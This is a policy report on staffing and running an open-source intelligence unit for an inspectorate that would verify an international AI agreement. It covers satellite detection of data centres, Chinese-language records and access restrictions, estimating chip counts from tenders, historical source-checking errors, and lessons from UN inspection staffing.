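Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts can reliably tell AI data centres from ordinary ones in satellite images, though they suggest that cooling may be the best clue. It was at Horinger, where Epoch AI judged that one of the three zones was not for AI because it had too little cooling. But cooling can mislead in both directions. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Bitcoin mines need a lot of cooling and do no AI work. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of one in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, advertised this one as revealing "true operational activity". The heat is good evidence that machines are running, but it could come from either a bitcoin mine or an AI training run.

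Nuclear sites are often easier to recognise in satellite images than data centres. A plant that concentrates uranium ore has settling tanks, a waste pile and chemical stores, laid out to suit the process. A data centre is mostly a large box with electrical and cooling equipment, much of which other industries also use. The difference is smaller for uranium enrichment plants, which can look like ordinary factories. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* describes a suspected enrichment plant in Syria that turned out to be a cotton mill, and a hotel in Shiraz, Iran, whose round foundations resembled those of a reactor. Even experienced nuclear analysts have to guard against such mistakes, and analysts of data centres should expect to make more of them.

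Small sites are even harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, a data centre looks more like an ordinary building, and there are far more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as an agreement's limits on computing power fall, finding hidden sites becomes unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites does. Many sites are missing from public maps even when nobody has tried to hide them. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power (plausible range 30 to 79 per cent). The database includes few sites from before 2024, and Epoch AI says that many smaller ones, below 100 megawatts, could add up to a significant amount.

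Analysts have less to notice when a state reuses a building, because there is no land clearing or new roof. At a former smelter, even the substation would already be there, and a row of new cooling units might be the only visible change. A state could also build underground, as the Soviet Union did when it put three plutonium reactors inside a mountain. It could hide the power supply too, as Iraq did when it buried about 1.5 kilometres of power line leading to a uranium enrichment site, and as Iran did when it disguised a substation as a workshop. An underground data centre would still have to release its heat, so analysts could look for warm vents or warm water nearby. They would have a better chance of seeing the excavation if they had images from the months of digging.

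### What to keep in house and what to buy

The unit needs its own analysts to choose where to look, identify equipment and write findings. Correct identification matters because one wrong label can produce an unrealistic figure for a whole building, as happened with Fairwater. The unit's analysts should also compare images with declarations, because the unit can't show declarations to a supplier. As with company registers, buying in bulk (a wide area, or regular images of many sites) would partly hide which building they suspect.

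The unit should also run its own version of the cooling model. Epoch AI had true cooling capacities for only two sites, but inspectors could read the labels on cooling equipment at every declared data centre they visit. The analysts could use those readings to correct the model and would gradually learn what cooling equipment looks like in different countries.

Suppliers sell most other products ready-made, including corrected and aligned images, change alerts and processed thermal images. The unit could start by paying specialists to interpret radar, since the IAEA still wants outside help with new kinds of satellite data. Public databases such as Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which covered 86 sites in September 2026, would save months of work on well-known sites. The unit should not yet pay much for software meant to find data centres automatically. The Federation of American Scientists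 considers automatic detection mostly conceptual, because data centres vary so much and resemble other industrial buildings. Governments and suppliers can withhold images, so the unit should have contracts with companies in several countries.

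## How would the unit collect and read Chinese-language sources?

A satellite image can show that a data centre in Inner Mongolia is running, but not who owns the chips, which model they are or how many more the owner plans to buy. Chinese officials, companies and engineers record much of this and publish some of it. The unit would have to get those records from abroad and read them correctly, without putting people in China at risk of arrest.

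### What the records contain

| Source | What it can show about AI computing | Access from abroad in 2026 | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local project approvals | Who plans to build, where, at what cost and in how many phases | Patchy, because many local government websites do not load | Developers plan more than they build |
| Energy and environmental reviews | Expected electricity use, cooling and backup power | Patchy, for the same reason | Figures may describe the final design, not the first phase |
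| Public tenders | Type and number of servers, price and delivery date | Partial, since China restricted some databases in 2023 | The buyer may cancel, and private companies can buy without a tender |
| Stock-exchange filings | Large purchases, leases and spending | Probably good | They cover only listed companies, which may not name customers |
| Company registries | Owners, directors and addresses | Poor, because the main commercial databases exclude foreign users | A shell company can hide the real owner |
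| Job advertisements | Where a company needs technicians, and for what equipment | Mixed, since some platforms may require a Chinese phone number | Employers may advertise jobs they never fill |
| Papers and theses | Which chips researchers used, and how many | Mostly good again since 2024 | The authors may have rented the chips elsewhere |
| Patents | Work on chips, networks or cooling | Good through foreign databases | A patent describes an idea, which the company may never use |
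| Social media posts | Photographs, dates and complaints from people near a site | Poor without a Chinese phone number | Many users may repeat one rumour |

These records are most useful when combined. In July 2025 Bloomberg journalists compared investment approvals, tenders and company filings, and found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about 30 data centres in China's western desert. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that the journalists also confirmed a construction site near Yiwu, in Xinjiang. The United States restricts exports of such chips to China, and RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted the buyers could get so many. The documents were good evidence of a plan and a building site, but much weaker evidence that the buyers had the chips or could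 get them.

Missing documents can also mislead analysts. Chinese disclosure rules cover government bodies but not Communist Party organs or public universities, as Brussee and von Carnap (2024) explain in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*. They calculate that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88 per cent of its policy documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022. Science and technology became especially opaque. After 2019, for example, the science ministry stopped publishing the value of grants for major national projects. So if analysts find no record of a grant for a new cluster, they can't conclude that none was awarded.

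### What has closed since 2021

The large commercial databases began to restrict foreign access after China introduced security reviews for data exports in September 2022. Wind, the country's biggest financial data provider, stopped giving users abroad information on who controls companies and on some land and home sales (Zhu and Xie, 2023, *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*). More than ten foreign customers whom Bloomberg (2023) contacted could still use its other data. The company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha also shut out foreign users. A third, Aiqicha, still had a notice on its website in November 2025 refusing visitors from outside the mainland.

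China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese research, has partly reopened to users abroad. On 1 April 2023 it suspended their full-text downloads of theses, conference papers, patents and statistics (Council on East Asian Libraries, *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension*, 2023), citing data-export rules (CNKI, *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services*). A year later the theses and statistical yearbooks were available again (California Digital Library, *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*, 2024). CNKI had also removed some journal articles over copyright. In April 2024 its distributor, East View, still listed the patent database as suspended (*Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*).

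Government websites matter most to the unit because project approvals and reviews normally appear there. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) tested all 13,508 official sites in November 2025 through home internet connections in 14 places. It found that 91.3 per cent loaded normally from Shanghai, 66.4 per cent from Hong Kong and 46.7 per cent from the Netherlands.

Brussee estimates that about 10 per cent of the sites deliberately block foreign visitors, while some 40 per cent time out, mainly because of poor connections deep inside China. The blocking follows no national pattern. Anhui and Henan provinces block widely, and some government bodies in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang prevent foreign computers from finding their sites' addresses. Jiangxi blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and later reopened them. Li (2026), in *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, reports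 that more sites had become unreachable by June 2026.

Documents also disappear after publication. Brussee and von Carnap found that 22 per cent of links to policy documents had stopped working within two years. Most losses came from website changes or inaccessible sites, and a working site had dropped the document in only 2 per cent of cases. The unit should therefore save every potentially useful document when it first finds it, whether or not anyone seems likely to hide it.

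### Getting round the closures

The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) describes how foreign researchers get round these restrictions. They use virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in China, and get documents from closed databases through sellers on the shopping site Taobao.

The draft mandate would usually forbid both methods. A website that blocks foreign visitors has a barrier, even if a cheap subscription can get around it. The unit also may not buy material that it may not collect itself. Borrowing a Chinese phone number would be worse, because these numbers are linked to the holder's identity card. An analyst would be using another person's identity and exposing that person to the police.

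When a site merely times out, the unit could allow more time, retry at quiet hours or use a server in Hong Kong, because nobody has forbidden the visit. Time-outs affect about four times as many sites as deliberate blocks, so these steps could recover a good deal of material without breaking the mandate. The inspectorate would need an access clause in the agreement to reach the blocked sites and the company registries.

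### Laws that put people at risk

China's revised anti-espionage law, passed in April 2023, bans the transfer of any information related to national security, according to Zhu and Xie. The law does not define national security. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told The China Project that even publicly available information could therefore fall under the ban. Officials can also treat a document as a state secret even if it has no secrecy marking.

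Under the data-export rules, a Chinese supplier might have to pass a security review before selling the unit a copy of a business register, and the regulator could refuse permission.

Another rule comes close to describing the unit's work. In 2022 the State Council told officials to prevent leaks of state secrets "caused by data aggregation", meaning that someone might combine harmless records to reveal a secret. Brussee reports that regulations issued in 2024 repeated the concern. An analyst who used a planning notice, a pump order and three job advertisements to locate a data centre would be aggregating data in this way.

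People who gather information in China risk police questioning and detention. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations company, and detained five local employees. Police questioned staff at the consultancy Bain in Shanghai soon afterwards. Non-governmental analysts have also faced police investigations and detention, according to *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024).

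The agreement could give the inspectorate's officials legal immunity, but a freelance researcher in Chengdu would have none unless the agreement also covered freelancers. The unit should not pay anyone in mainland China to collect information until Beijing has accepted in writing that the work is lawful and changed its domestic rules to match. Researchers elsewhere who have relatives in China also face a risk, and their own immunity would not protect those relatives.

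### From petaflops to chips

Suppose an analyst finds a tender for a Chinese AI data centre with a capacity of "2000P", including 800P in the first phase. P stands for petaflops (10^15 calculations per second). Dividing the capacity by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips, but the same chip has several speeds.

A chip's speed depends partly on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. According to Epoch AI, an Nvidia H100 reaches about 1.98 petaflops at 8-bit precision. At 16 bits it is about half as fast. Nvidia's data sheets normally double these figures by assuming "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations and doesn't apply to most work.

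The chip model matters too. Epoch AI's figures for the Horinger campus imply that one Huawei Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100, or roughly 1 petaflops at 8 bits. The table uses half that speed for 16 bits, which is an assumption.

| Chip and counting method | Chips in the whole project (2,000 petaflops) | Chips in the first phase (800 petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 505 | 202 |
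| H100, 8-bit | 1,011 | 404 |
| H100, 16-bit | 2,021 | 808 |
| Ascend 950, 8-bit | 2,000 | 800 |
| Ascend 950, 16-bit | 4,000 | 1,600 |

The estimates range from about 200 to 4,000 chips, and probably none are installed on the day the tender is published. If the figure were for ordinary 32-bit precision, the whole project would need about 30,000 H100s.

The analyst can use the budget to rule out some of these answers. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, 505 H100s would cost about $16 million, 2,021 would cost $63 million and 30,000 would cost more than $900 million. Every row in the table is well above the draft superintelligence treaty's threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents, so the state would have to declare a completed first phase whichever row was correct. The analyst still needs to know which row is correct to check the number of chips the state declared.

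Translation software can correctly turn "2000P" into "2,000 petaflops" without settling which of these possibilities applies. A trained reader would search the technical annex for the precision and for 稀疏 (sparse), then check whether the text describes the capacity as 规划 (planned), 在建 (under construction) or 投运 (in operation). The reader would also check the counting words, because 台 normally counts servers and 张 counts the cards inside them.

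Journalists made this kind of mistake with the Xinjiang plans. AleksandarK's *China Plans to Deploy 115,000 NVIDIA AI GPUs Across 36 Data Centers* equated 625 servers with "roughly 2,000 chips", but at eight chips per server they would contain 5,000. The article probably used the figure for a first phase, which 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes as 250 servers with 2,000 chips.

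Place names lose information in the same way. The Yiwu in Xinjiang is written 伊吾, while a much better-known Yiwu, a trading city more than 2,500 kilometres away near the east coast, is written 义乌. An analyst working only from English could link the tender to the wrong place.

National totals are no safer to compare. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) gives China's AI computing capacity as 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025 (an exaflops is 1,000 petaflops). Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gives the country's goal for that year as 105 exaflops. The two figures may well use different precisions or count different machines, so they are not good evidence that China exceeded its goal more than seven times over.

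### The Georgetown tunnel study

In 2011 a Georgetown University team drew a far more serious conclusion from Chinese material without checking where the material came from. Professor Phillip Karber and his students had spent three years studying the tunnels in which China keeps nuclear missiles. They used Google Earth satellite images, military documents, blogs and television shows, according to WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011) and The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011). Their 363-page study had prompted a congressional hearing and circulated among senior Pentagon officials before its release.

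The suggestion that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads drew most of the attention. *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen, 2011) estimated that it had about 240.

Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, examined the Chinese sources listed on one of Karber's slides, which included a figure of 2,350 warheads. In *Research in the Internet Age*, Kulacki (2011) reported that they were personal blog posts whose writers had seen the number online and were asking whether it was true. He then searched libraries in Hong Kong and California for its origin. His account in *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (2011) and that of his collaborator Jeffrey Lewis in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) give the following history:

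1. In October 1986 Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer, wrote in the British journal *Navy International* that China had produced about 1,230 warheads.
2. In September 1995 two sister magazines in Hong Kong printed very similar material. One of them, *The Trend*, gave the figure of 2,350 under a pseudonym.
3. A mathematics professor summarised that article on Usenet, an early internet discussion network. An anonymous user added an inaccurate list of nuclear facilities.
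4. An essay published in 1996 under the name of a student in Singapore repeated the Usenet material.
5. Chinese bloggers found these claims and discussed them.
6. In September 2011 Karber presented the blog posts as "Chinese statements".

An American estimate had apparently returned to the United States as Chinese evidence. The link between Hahn and the magazines is a strong inference, because both Hahn and *The Trend* wrote that strategic missiles carried 34 per cent of the warheads, and their other percentages were close. Kulacki acknowledged that there might be other explanations.

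The number came from a single article, although Karber defended the slide by saying that many Chinese sources repeated it. He also said that the number reportedly came from a leaked Chinese military document, but that leak is doubtful. Lewis writes that *The Trend* cited no such document and that the mathematician introduced that claim by mistake, whereas Kulacki describes *The Trend* as claiming one.

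One of the listed blogs named Hahn's article, so the team could have found the original source. Kulacki (2011) showed in *Prof. Karber Adjusts His Report on China's Nuclear Arsenal* that Karber left that blog out when he revised the slide in December 2011. The new slide included a production rate of 200 warheads a year, which Kulacki could not find in any of the listed sources. A later version attributed the 2,350 figure to "PRC '95 data", but the blog post it cited credited *The Trend* in its first sentence, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*.

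Kristensen tested the claim without using any of these texts. He calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium, whereas China had roughly 1.8 and 16 tons, respectively. He also found a mistake in the image analysis. The study identified a valley near Kunming as a missile base, apparently based on a post in an online military forum, but the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for the missile launchers. Kristensen thought the site looked more like a munitions depot.

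General Kehler, who commanded American nuclear forces, later rejected the high estimates and spoke of "several hundred" warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*. The tunnel research, which made up most of the study, may have been better. Kulacki criticized only the warhead numbers and offered to help check the team's other data.

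The unit could apply Kristensen's method to AI chips. If Chinese posts claimed that one province had 500,000 advanced chips, analysts could compare the number with factory output, known imports and the province's electricity supply. They could do this before finding the first post, and if the number proved impossible, they would not need to look for it.

### What outside programmes have achieved

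Other outside researchers have used Chinese records well enough to worry Beijing. The best-known group is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also at Georgetown, which publishes English translations of Chinese technology documents and its own analysis. In 2020, its researchers proposed that the US government set up a centre for open-source work on foreign science and technology.

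Think-tank analysts read thousands of public purchasing records and showed how China's armed forces obtained advanced chips from American companies, according to Fox News. American lawmakers used such findings when setting security and trade policy. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* reports that the research alarmed senior Chinese officials and was one reason they restricted foreign access to data. The restrictions covered procurement documents and patents, according to investingLive.

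The inspectorate should expect the same reaction if it publishes a finding with links to every Chinese record behind it. It could instead show its saved copies to member states and describe the sources to the public only in general terms. This would not fully protect the sources, because China, as a member, would also see the copies. Analysts should therefore save related documents before they put a question to Beijing.

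Commercial companies also collect Chinese data. One of them, Datenna, focuses on US government clients, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023). If the unit bought most of its Chinese material from such a company, Beijing could plausibly call the findings American.

### Equal treatment of the United States and others

The unit should treat China and the United States equally by trying to answer the same questions about both. Collecting the same documents in each wouldn't achieve this, because the two countries have different kinds of records.

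| Question | Typical Chinese record | Typical American record |
|---|---|---|
| Who is building, and where? | Project approval | Building permit or local tax agreement |
| How much power will the site need? | Energy review | Air-quality permit for generators, or a grid operator's notice |
| Which chips will it use? | Tender, if the buyer holds one | Company statement or financial filing |
| Who owns the site? | Company registry | State company register, which may not name the real owner |

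American records are easier to access from most countries, but they also have large gaps. Some construction records are not public because state and local rules vary, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. AI developers often rent computing from other companies under secret agreements, so even a complete set of permits may not show who uses a site. The Federation of American Scientists warns against relying on permits and company publications alone.

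Existing research could bias the unit's work as well. Epoch AI's public database consists mostly of American data centres, and the unit's starting lists may too. Unless the unit made a deliberate effort to cover other countries, this would add to the unfairness towards countries that publish a lot. Analysts might also trust Chinese claims too much or too little because they had fewer ways to check them.

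Brussee notes that a range of American government and military websites also block users in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese officials might therefore be unable to open a page that the unit cited against an American company. The unit should give every member a saved copy and the original text of any passage it has translated.

The unit will also need people who can read sources from other parties. By 2009 the IAEA was searching beyond its official languages, using multilingual collectors and regional centres paid for by member states, according to Barletta and colleagues. It then had too few people to translate everything it wanted. Translation software has since solved most of that problem, but the unit would still need someone who knows how, for example, the United Arab Emirates approves a power connection.

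### Chinese staff and Beijing's consent

An analyst who grew up in China or has worked there for years may know which office normally publishes an energy review and notice when one is missing. They would also be more likely to recognise *The Trend* as a source that some Chinese scholars regard as gossip. Chinese speakers from other countries could supply some of this knowledge, but the unit should also employ Chinese nationals. The Chinese government would find it harder to dismiss a conclusion as ignorant or hostile if a Chinese analyst had tried to disprove it.

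The main objection is that the Chinese government could pressure those analysts or their families. American officials might also suspect the analysts of passing on what the unit knew. Pairing analysts of different nationalities on important findings would make it harder for one person to suppress evidence, though it would not protect anyone's relatives. The same pairing should apply to work on the United States, because American analysts could face pressure from their own government.

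The inspectorate should also ask Beijing for regular bulk copies of every province's public project approvals, energy reviews and tenders. The United States could do the same with its permits and grid notices. Bulk copies would hide which records interest the analysts and spare the unit from using thousands of unreliable websites.

A government could remove incriminating documents before handing over its data, so the unit should keep collecting documents independently and compare them with the official copy. If it had saved 200 approvals and five were missing from the official copy, it could ask about those five. The government might also miss some revealing records, because a county official who approved a substation may not know that its customer is secret.

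Beijing might agree because closed sources encourage bad estimates. When CSET lost some of its access in 2023, its spokeswoman Tessa Baker warned in The China Project that people could end up with "exaggerated perceptions of China's technical advances" based on hearsay. Under an AI agreement, an exaggerated estimate could lead to an unnecessary inspection.

If Beijing refused, the unit could still work from outside China, using the sources that remain open. Its reports should list the registries and provincial websites it could not reach, so that readers don't assume those sources contained nothing. It should also tell applicants with family in China, before they accept a job, that it cannot protect their relatives.

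## Who should work in the unit, and on what terms?

The unit's staff have to read difficult documents in several languages, understand computer hardware, and convince rival governments that they work only for the inspectorate. These needs conflict because the people who know a country best usually come from it or learned about it while working for another government.

### Eight jobs

The IAEA's vacancy notices are the best guide to the jobs, since its analysts do similar work. They use the UN's professional grades, in which P2 is a junior post and P5 a senior one. The *Satellite Imagery Analyst (P3)* post (2025) is for someone who can interpret images from several kinds of sensor, help check declarations and sometimes join an inspection. The *Safeguards Information Analyst (Nuclear Trade)(P4)* post is for a specialist in procurement networks who also trains colleagues. The *Senior Safeguards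 Analyst (Nuclear Fuel Cycle) (P5)* post is for an expert on sensitive technology such as uranium enrichment, and an AI unit would similarly need an expert on chips and cooling.

| Job | Work in the unit | Nearest IAEA post | Minimum experience for that post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collector | Finds and saves documents, corrects the software's tags and passes on possible leads | IAEA associate open-source analyst, P2 | 2 years |
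| Country analyst | Keeps one state's file, compares it with the declaration and writes findings | IAEA open-source analyst, P3, or IAEA team leader, P4 | 5 years at P3, 7 at P4 |
| Language specialist | Checks important translations, updates search terms and explains local procedures | No close match | None to compare |
| Imagery analyst | Orders and interprets satellite images | IAEA imagery analyst, P3 | 5 years |
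| Chip and data-centre engineer | Estimates computing power and tests technical explanations | IAEA open-source technology expert | 5 years |
| Trade analyst | Follows chips and servers through customs records, tenders and resellers | IAEA nuclear trade analyst, P4 | 7 years, including 5 on procurement, export controls or customs |
| Data engineer | Runs the archive and databases, and tests AI tools | IAEA statistical analyst for environmental samples (a loose match) | 5 years |
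| Editor-reviewer | Challenges drafts, checks sources and probabilities, and records errors | IAEA senior open-source analyst, P5 | 10 years |

The founders would need to adapt these notices. All the posts in the table require excellent English and list Chinese only as an asset, but an AI unit would have to require Chinese for several jobs. Most of the notices also specify years of nuclear work. Nobody has comparable experience of verifying an AI agreement, so the unit should recruit from neighbouring fields such as export control, electricity planning, data-centre construction, investigative journalism and nuclear safeguards.

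AI agents can now do much of a text collector's searching, so the unit may need few collectors. It should still hire some, because someone who has spent two years confirming and discarding leads will probably make a better country analyst than someone who has only read the software's summaries.

### Staff on loan: the Iraq inspections

The inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War are the main test of whether governments should lend staff to an inspectorate. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), set up under an April 1991 Security Council resolution, had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, mostly with its own staff. UNSCOM had no staff of its own, and in October 1991 its chairman complained that it had no approved budget either.

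Governments therefore lent and paid for nearly all of UNSCOM's staff. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, reviewed the results in *Observations and Lessons Learned*. It reported that the loans let UNSCOM start quickly, with a first team in Iraq within two months. Many countries sent their best experts at first but later tended to send less experienced ones. UNSCOM often couldn't get the same inspectors back for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about the sites and the people.

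The political damage became public in early 1999. On 6 January, American officials acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence from the UN inspectors, but called it a by-product of the inspectors' work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). According to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reposted, the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that the inspectors had secretly installed.

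On 2 March the Post reported a separate operation. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had allegedly hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that, unlike with the radio monitoring, UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and both of UNSCOM's chairmen denied any knowledge of the operation. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew.

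The Clinton administration confirmed the radio monitoring, but the account of the hidden antennas relies on unnamed officials. Neither episode shows that inspectors on loan falsified their findings, and UNMOVIC later judged that the inspections had largely succeeded in disarming Iraq. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of collecting intelligence for a few governments, and it could now cite an American admission.

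A Security Council panel on the future of the inspections advised the UN to employ more of the staff directly and limit its use of people paid by governments (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The panel also advised that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so it would be hard to dismiss the panel as hostile to UNSCOM.

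The Council created UNMOVIC that December. Most of its staff became UN employees under an organisational plan published the following April (United Nations, 2000). Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government, and governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC could use cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval. The Arms Control Association describes the change as partly an attempt to keep national intelligence agents out of inspection teams.

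Governments did lose some control over hiring. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as he knew, seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC, and that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the British government whom it hired (Hansard, 2002).

UNMOVIC's first chairman, Hans Blix, also had to decide how much of UNSCOM's experience to keep. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and some governments wanted a fresh start. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, Blix said he wanted both new people and institutional memory. Former UNSCOM staff could apply in open competition, and UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced ones. The Washington Institute reported that some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping out people with arms-control experience. A demand for neutral staff can therefore also be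 a way to weaken an inspectorate.

UNMOVIC considered its own approach better, partly because Iraq could not plausibly accuse people of so many nationalities of sharing a hidden agenda. This is modest support, since UNMOVIC was judging itself and its inspections lasted only from late 2002 into 2003. New contracts would not have exposed a hidden antenna, but UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, which addressed that risk more directly. In an open-source unit, the equivalent danger is that a borrowed data engineer or a donated search program could copy the unit's search log for a government.

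An AI inspectorate should not copy all of UNMOVIC's arrangements. At UNMOVIC, one small office both analysed open sources and received governments' intelligence. Intelligence therefore came in through a single controlled channel, but the draft mandate separates the two tasks.

### Which contracts to offer

| Arrangement | Who has leverage over the person | Effect on the unit's memory | Best use |
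|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | Mainly the inspectorate | Strongest | Language specialists and the archive |
| Fixed-term contract | Whoever decides on renewal | Good if most people can renew | Most other jobs |
| Cost-free expert | The government that pays | The knowledge may leave when the funding ends | Training and new tools |
| Secondment | The government that employs the person and can call them back | Weak | Short emergencies, away from country files |
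| Consultancy | The consultant's other clients | Weak unless the consultant documents the work | Narrow technical questions |

The IAEA mainly uses fixed terms. Its imagery post was for 36 months, and an IAEA (2025) vacancy list also shows temporary posts of 24 months. Under its rotation policy, professional staff normally leave within seven years. Rotation brings in new people and makes it harder for anyone to treat a country file as personal property. But people who know they must leave may start to think about which government or company will hire them next.

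The unit also loses knowledge when staff rotate out. On a country file with three analysts who each stay for seven years, one will leave about every two years and four months. If each leaves after a single three-year contract, one will leave every year. Founding staff hired in the same year would also reach the seven-year limit together. The unit should give its first staff contracts of different lengths and exempt a few language and archive posts from the limit. Building and retaining knowledge is one of the IAEA's priorities for its safeguards department.

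Contract renewal can also put pressure on staff. UNMOVIC saw an advantage in fixed terms because its chairman could decline to renew a weak employee's contract. But a chairman could do the same to a good analyst who had annoyed a powerful member, so a small panel should decide on renewals and give its reasons in writing.

UNMOVIC treated cost-free experts as an exception, but the IAEA still uses them for specialised work that, according to UKNNL, it cannot cover with a permanent post. An AI unit could use such an expert to teach its staff to interpret radar images, but should not give the expert a country file or access to declarations or the search log. The same limits should apply to secondees, and the inspectorate should tell all its members who pays each expert and secondee.

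Direct hiring need not take years, although the founders will be tempted to borrow more people than this because their inspectorate, like UNSCOM, will start with no staff. UNMOVIC began work in March 2000, and in June Blix thought it could not inspect before the end of August, roughly six months after it began. He did, however, have UNSCOM files and some of its staff.

UNMOVIC also trained a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries and hired them on short-term UN contracts when needed. Everyone on the roster had several weeks of training, whereas UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days before a mission and other inspectors none. An AI unit could use a roster for rare skills such as chip packaging, but it should exclude anyone who still works for a company it might investigate.

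The unit also needs to protect its analysts' time. UNSCOM's headquarters staff both prepared inspections and assessed the results, which left them little time to study information from outside. UNMOVIC gave the two jobs to separate divisions and planned to rotate people between them, but once inspections began, the divisions competed for the same few experienced staff. Analysts should visit data centres so that they understand what they see in documents and images, but the inspectorate should limit how many weeks a year its inspectors can borrow analysts.

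### Pay, shares and former employers

The IAEA's job notices give a tax-free starting salary plus an allowance that varies with the cost of living. The total is about $85,000 a year for a P2 open-source analyst, $109,000 for a P3, $131,000 for a P4 analyst and $139,000 for a P5, though the notices may not all date from the same year. Staff pay pension and health contributions from these sums, but may receive help with rent and school fees.

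At an assumed tax rate of 35 per cent, a private employer would have to pay about $201,000 to match the P4 figure. An engineer earning an illustrative $400,000 at an AI company would take home about $260,000, twice as much as at the inspectorate, before counting any shares. Many of the unit's other recruits would not face this choice, because AI companies are unlikely to offer high salaries for expertise in Chinese planning notices or customs records. The UN salary would also be attractive to many academics, journalists and civil servants.

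The unit will have most trouble hiring its chip engineer and data engineer. It could look for people late in their careers, or offer two-year contracts to people who want a break from industry. The inspectorate could also use its own budget to pay a supplement for scarce skills. It should never let a government or company top up a salary, because that would bring back the problem of staff on loan.

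People who join from AI companies may still own company shares. Suppose an engineer owns $500,000 of shares in a cloud company, and a finding about an undeclared site would reduce their value by 10 per cent. The engineer would lose $50,000, more than a third of a P4 analyst's starting pay. Shares in a competitor are also a problem, because the same finding might raise their value.

The unit should ban its staff from holding individual shares, options or specialised funds in companies that develop AI, make its chips or run large data centres. The ban should also cover their partners and dependent children. Staff could keep broad index funds, even though these usually include some of the same companies, because a single finding by the unit would have little effect on the fund's value. A recruit who holds shares in a private company that cannot be sold quickly should declare them and stay out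 of work on that company and its main competitors.

New staff should not work on a former employer for two years, although they could answer colleagues' factual questions about how such companies operate. Rules on what staff do after they leave are harder to set. A long ban on joining AI companies would deter good engineers, especially if the rotation policy forced them to leave after seven years. Engineers would more readily accept a one-year ban on representing a company before the inspectorate and a duty to report job offers while still in post.

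### Background checks and pressure on families

The IAEA tells serious candidates that it may check their references and background. An AI inspectorate should run these checks itself rather than ask a candidate's government for approval, because a government could block a critic or vouch for its own intelligence officer. The inspectorate can confirm past jobs, degrees and publications, ask about debts and outside income, and require candidates to declare any work for an intelligence service. Past intelligence work should not automatically exclude candidates, since former analysts may be very good at this job, but their first file should not be about their own country or its main rival.

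Such checks will not reliably expose an officer with a carefully prepared history, so the unit also needs to record who opens each file. Blix said if he found anyone working for another agency, he would "throw them out". An AI inspectorate should put the same rule in every contract.

For some honest staff, the greater danger is pressure through their relatives. The unit cannot protect the relatives, but it can make the analyst a less useful target. Assessments should carry the unit's name, not the author's. Staff should be able to refuse or leave a file without giving a reason or losing pay or grade. If they report pressure, the head of the inspectorate should get their consent before raising it with the government concerned, because a complaint could make matters worse for their relatives.

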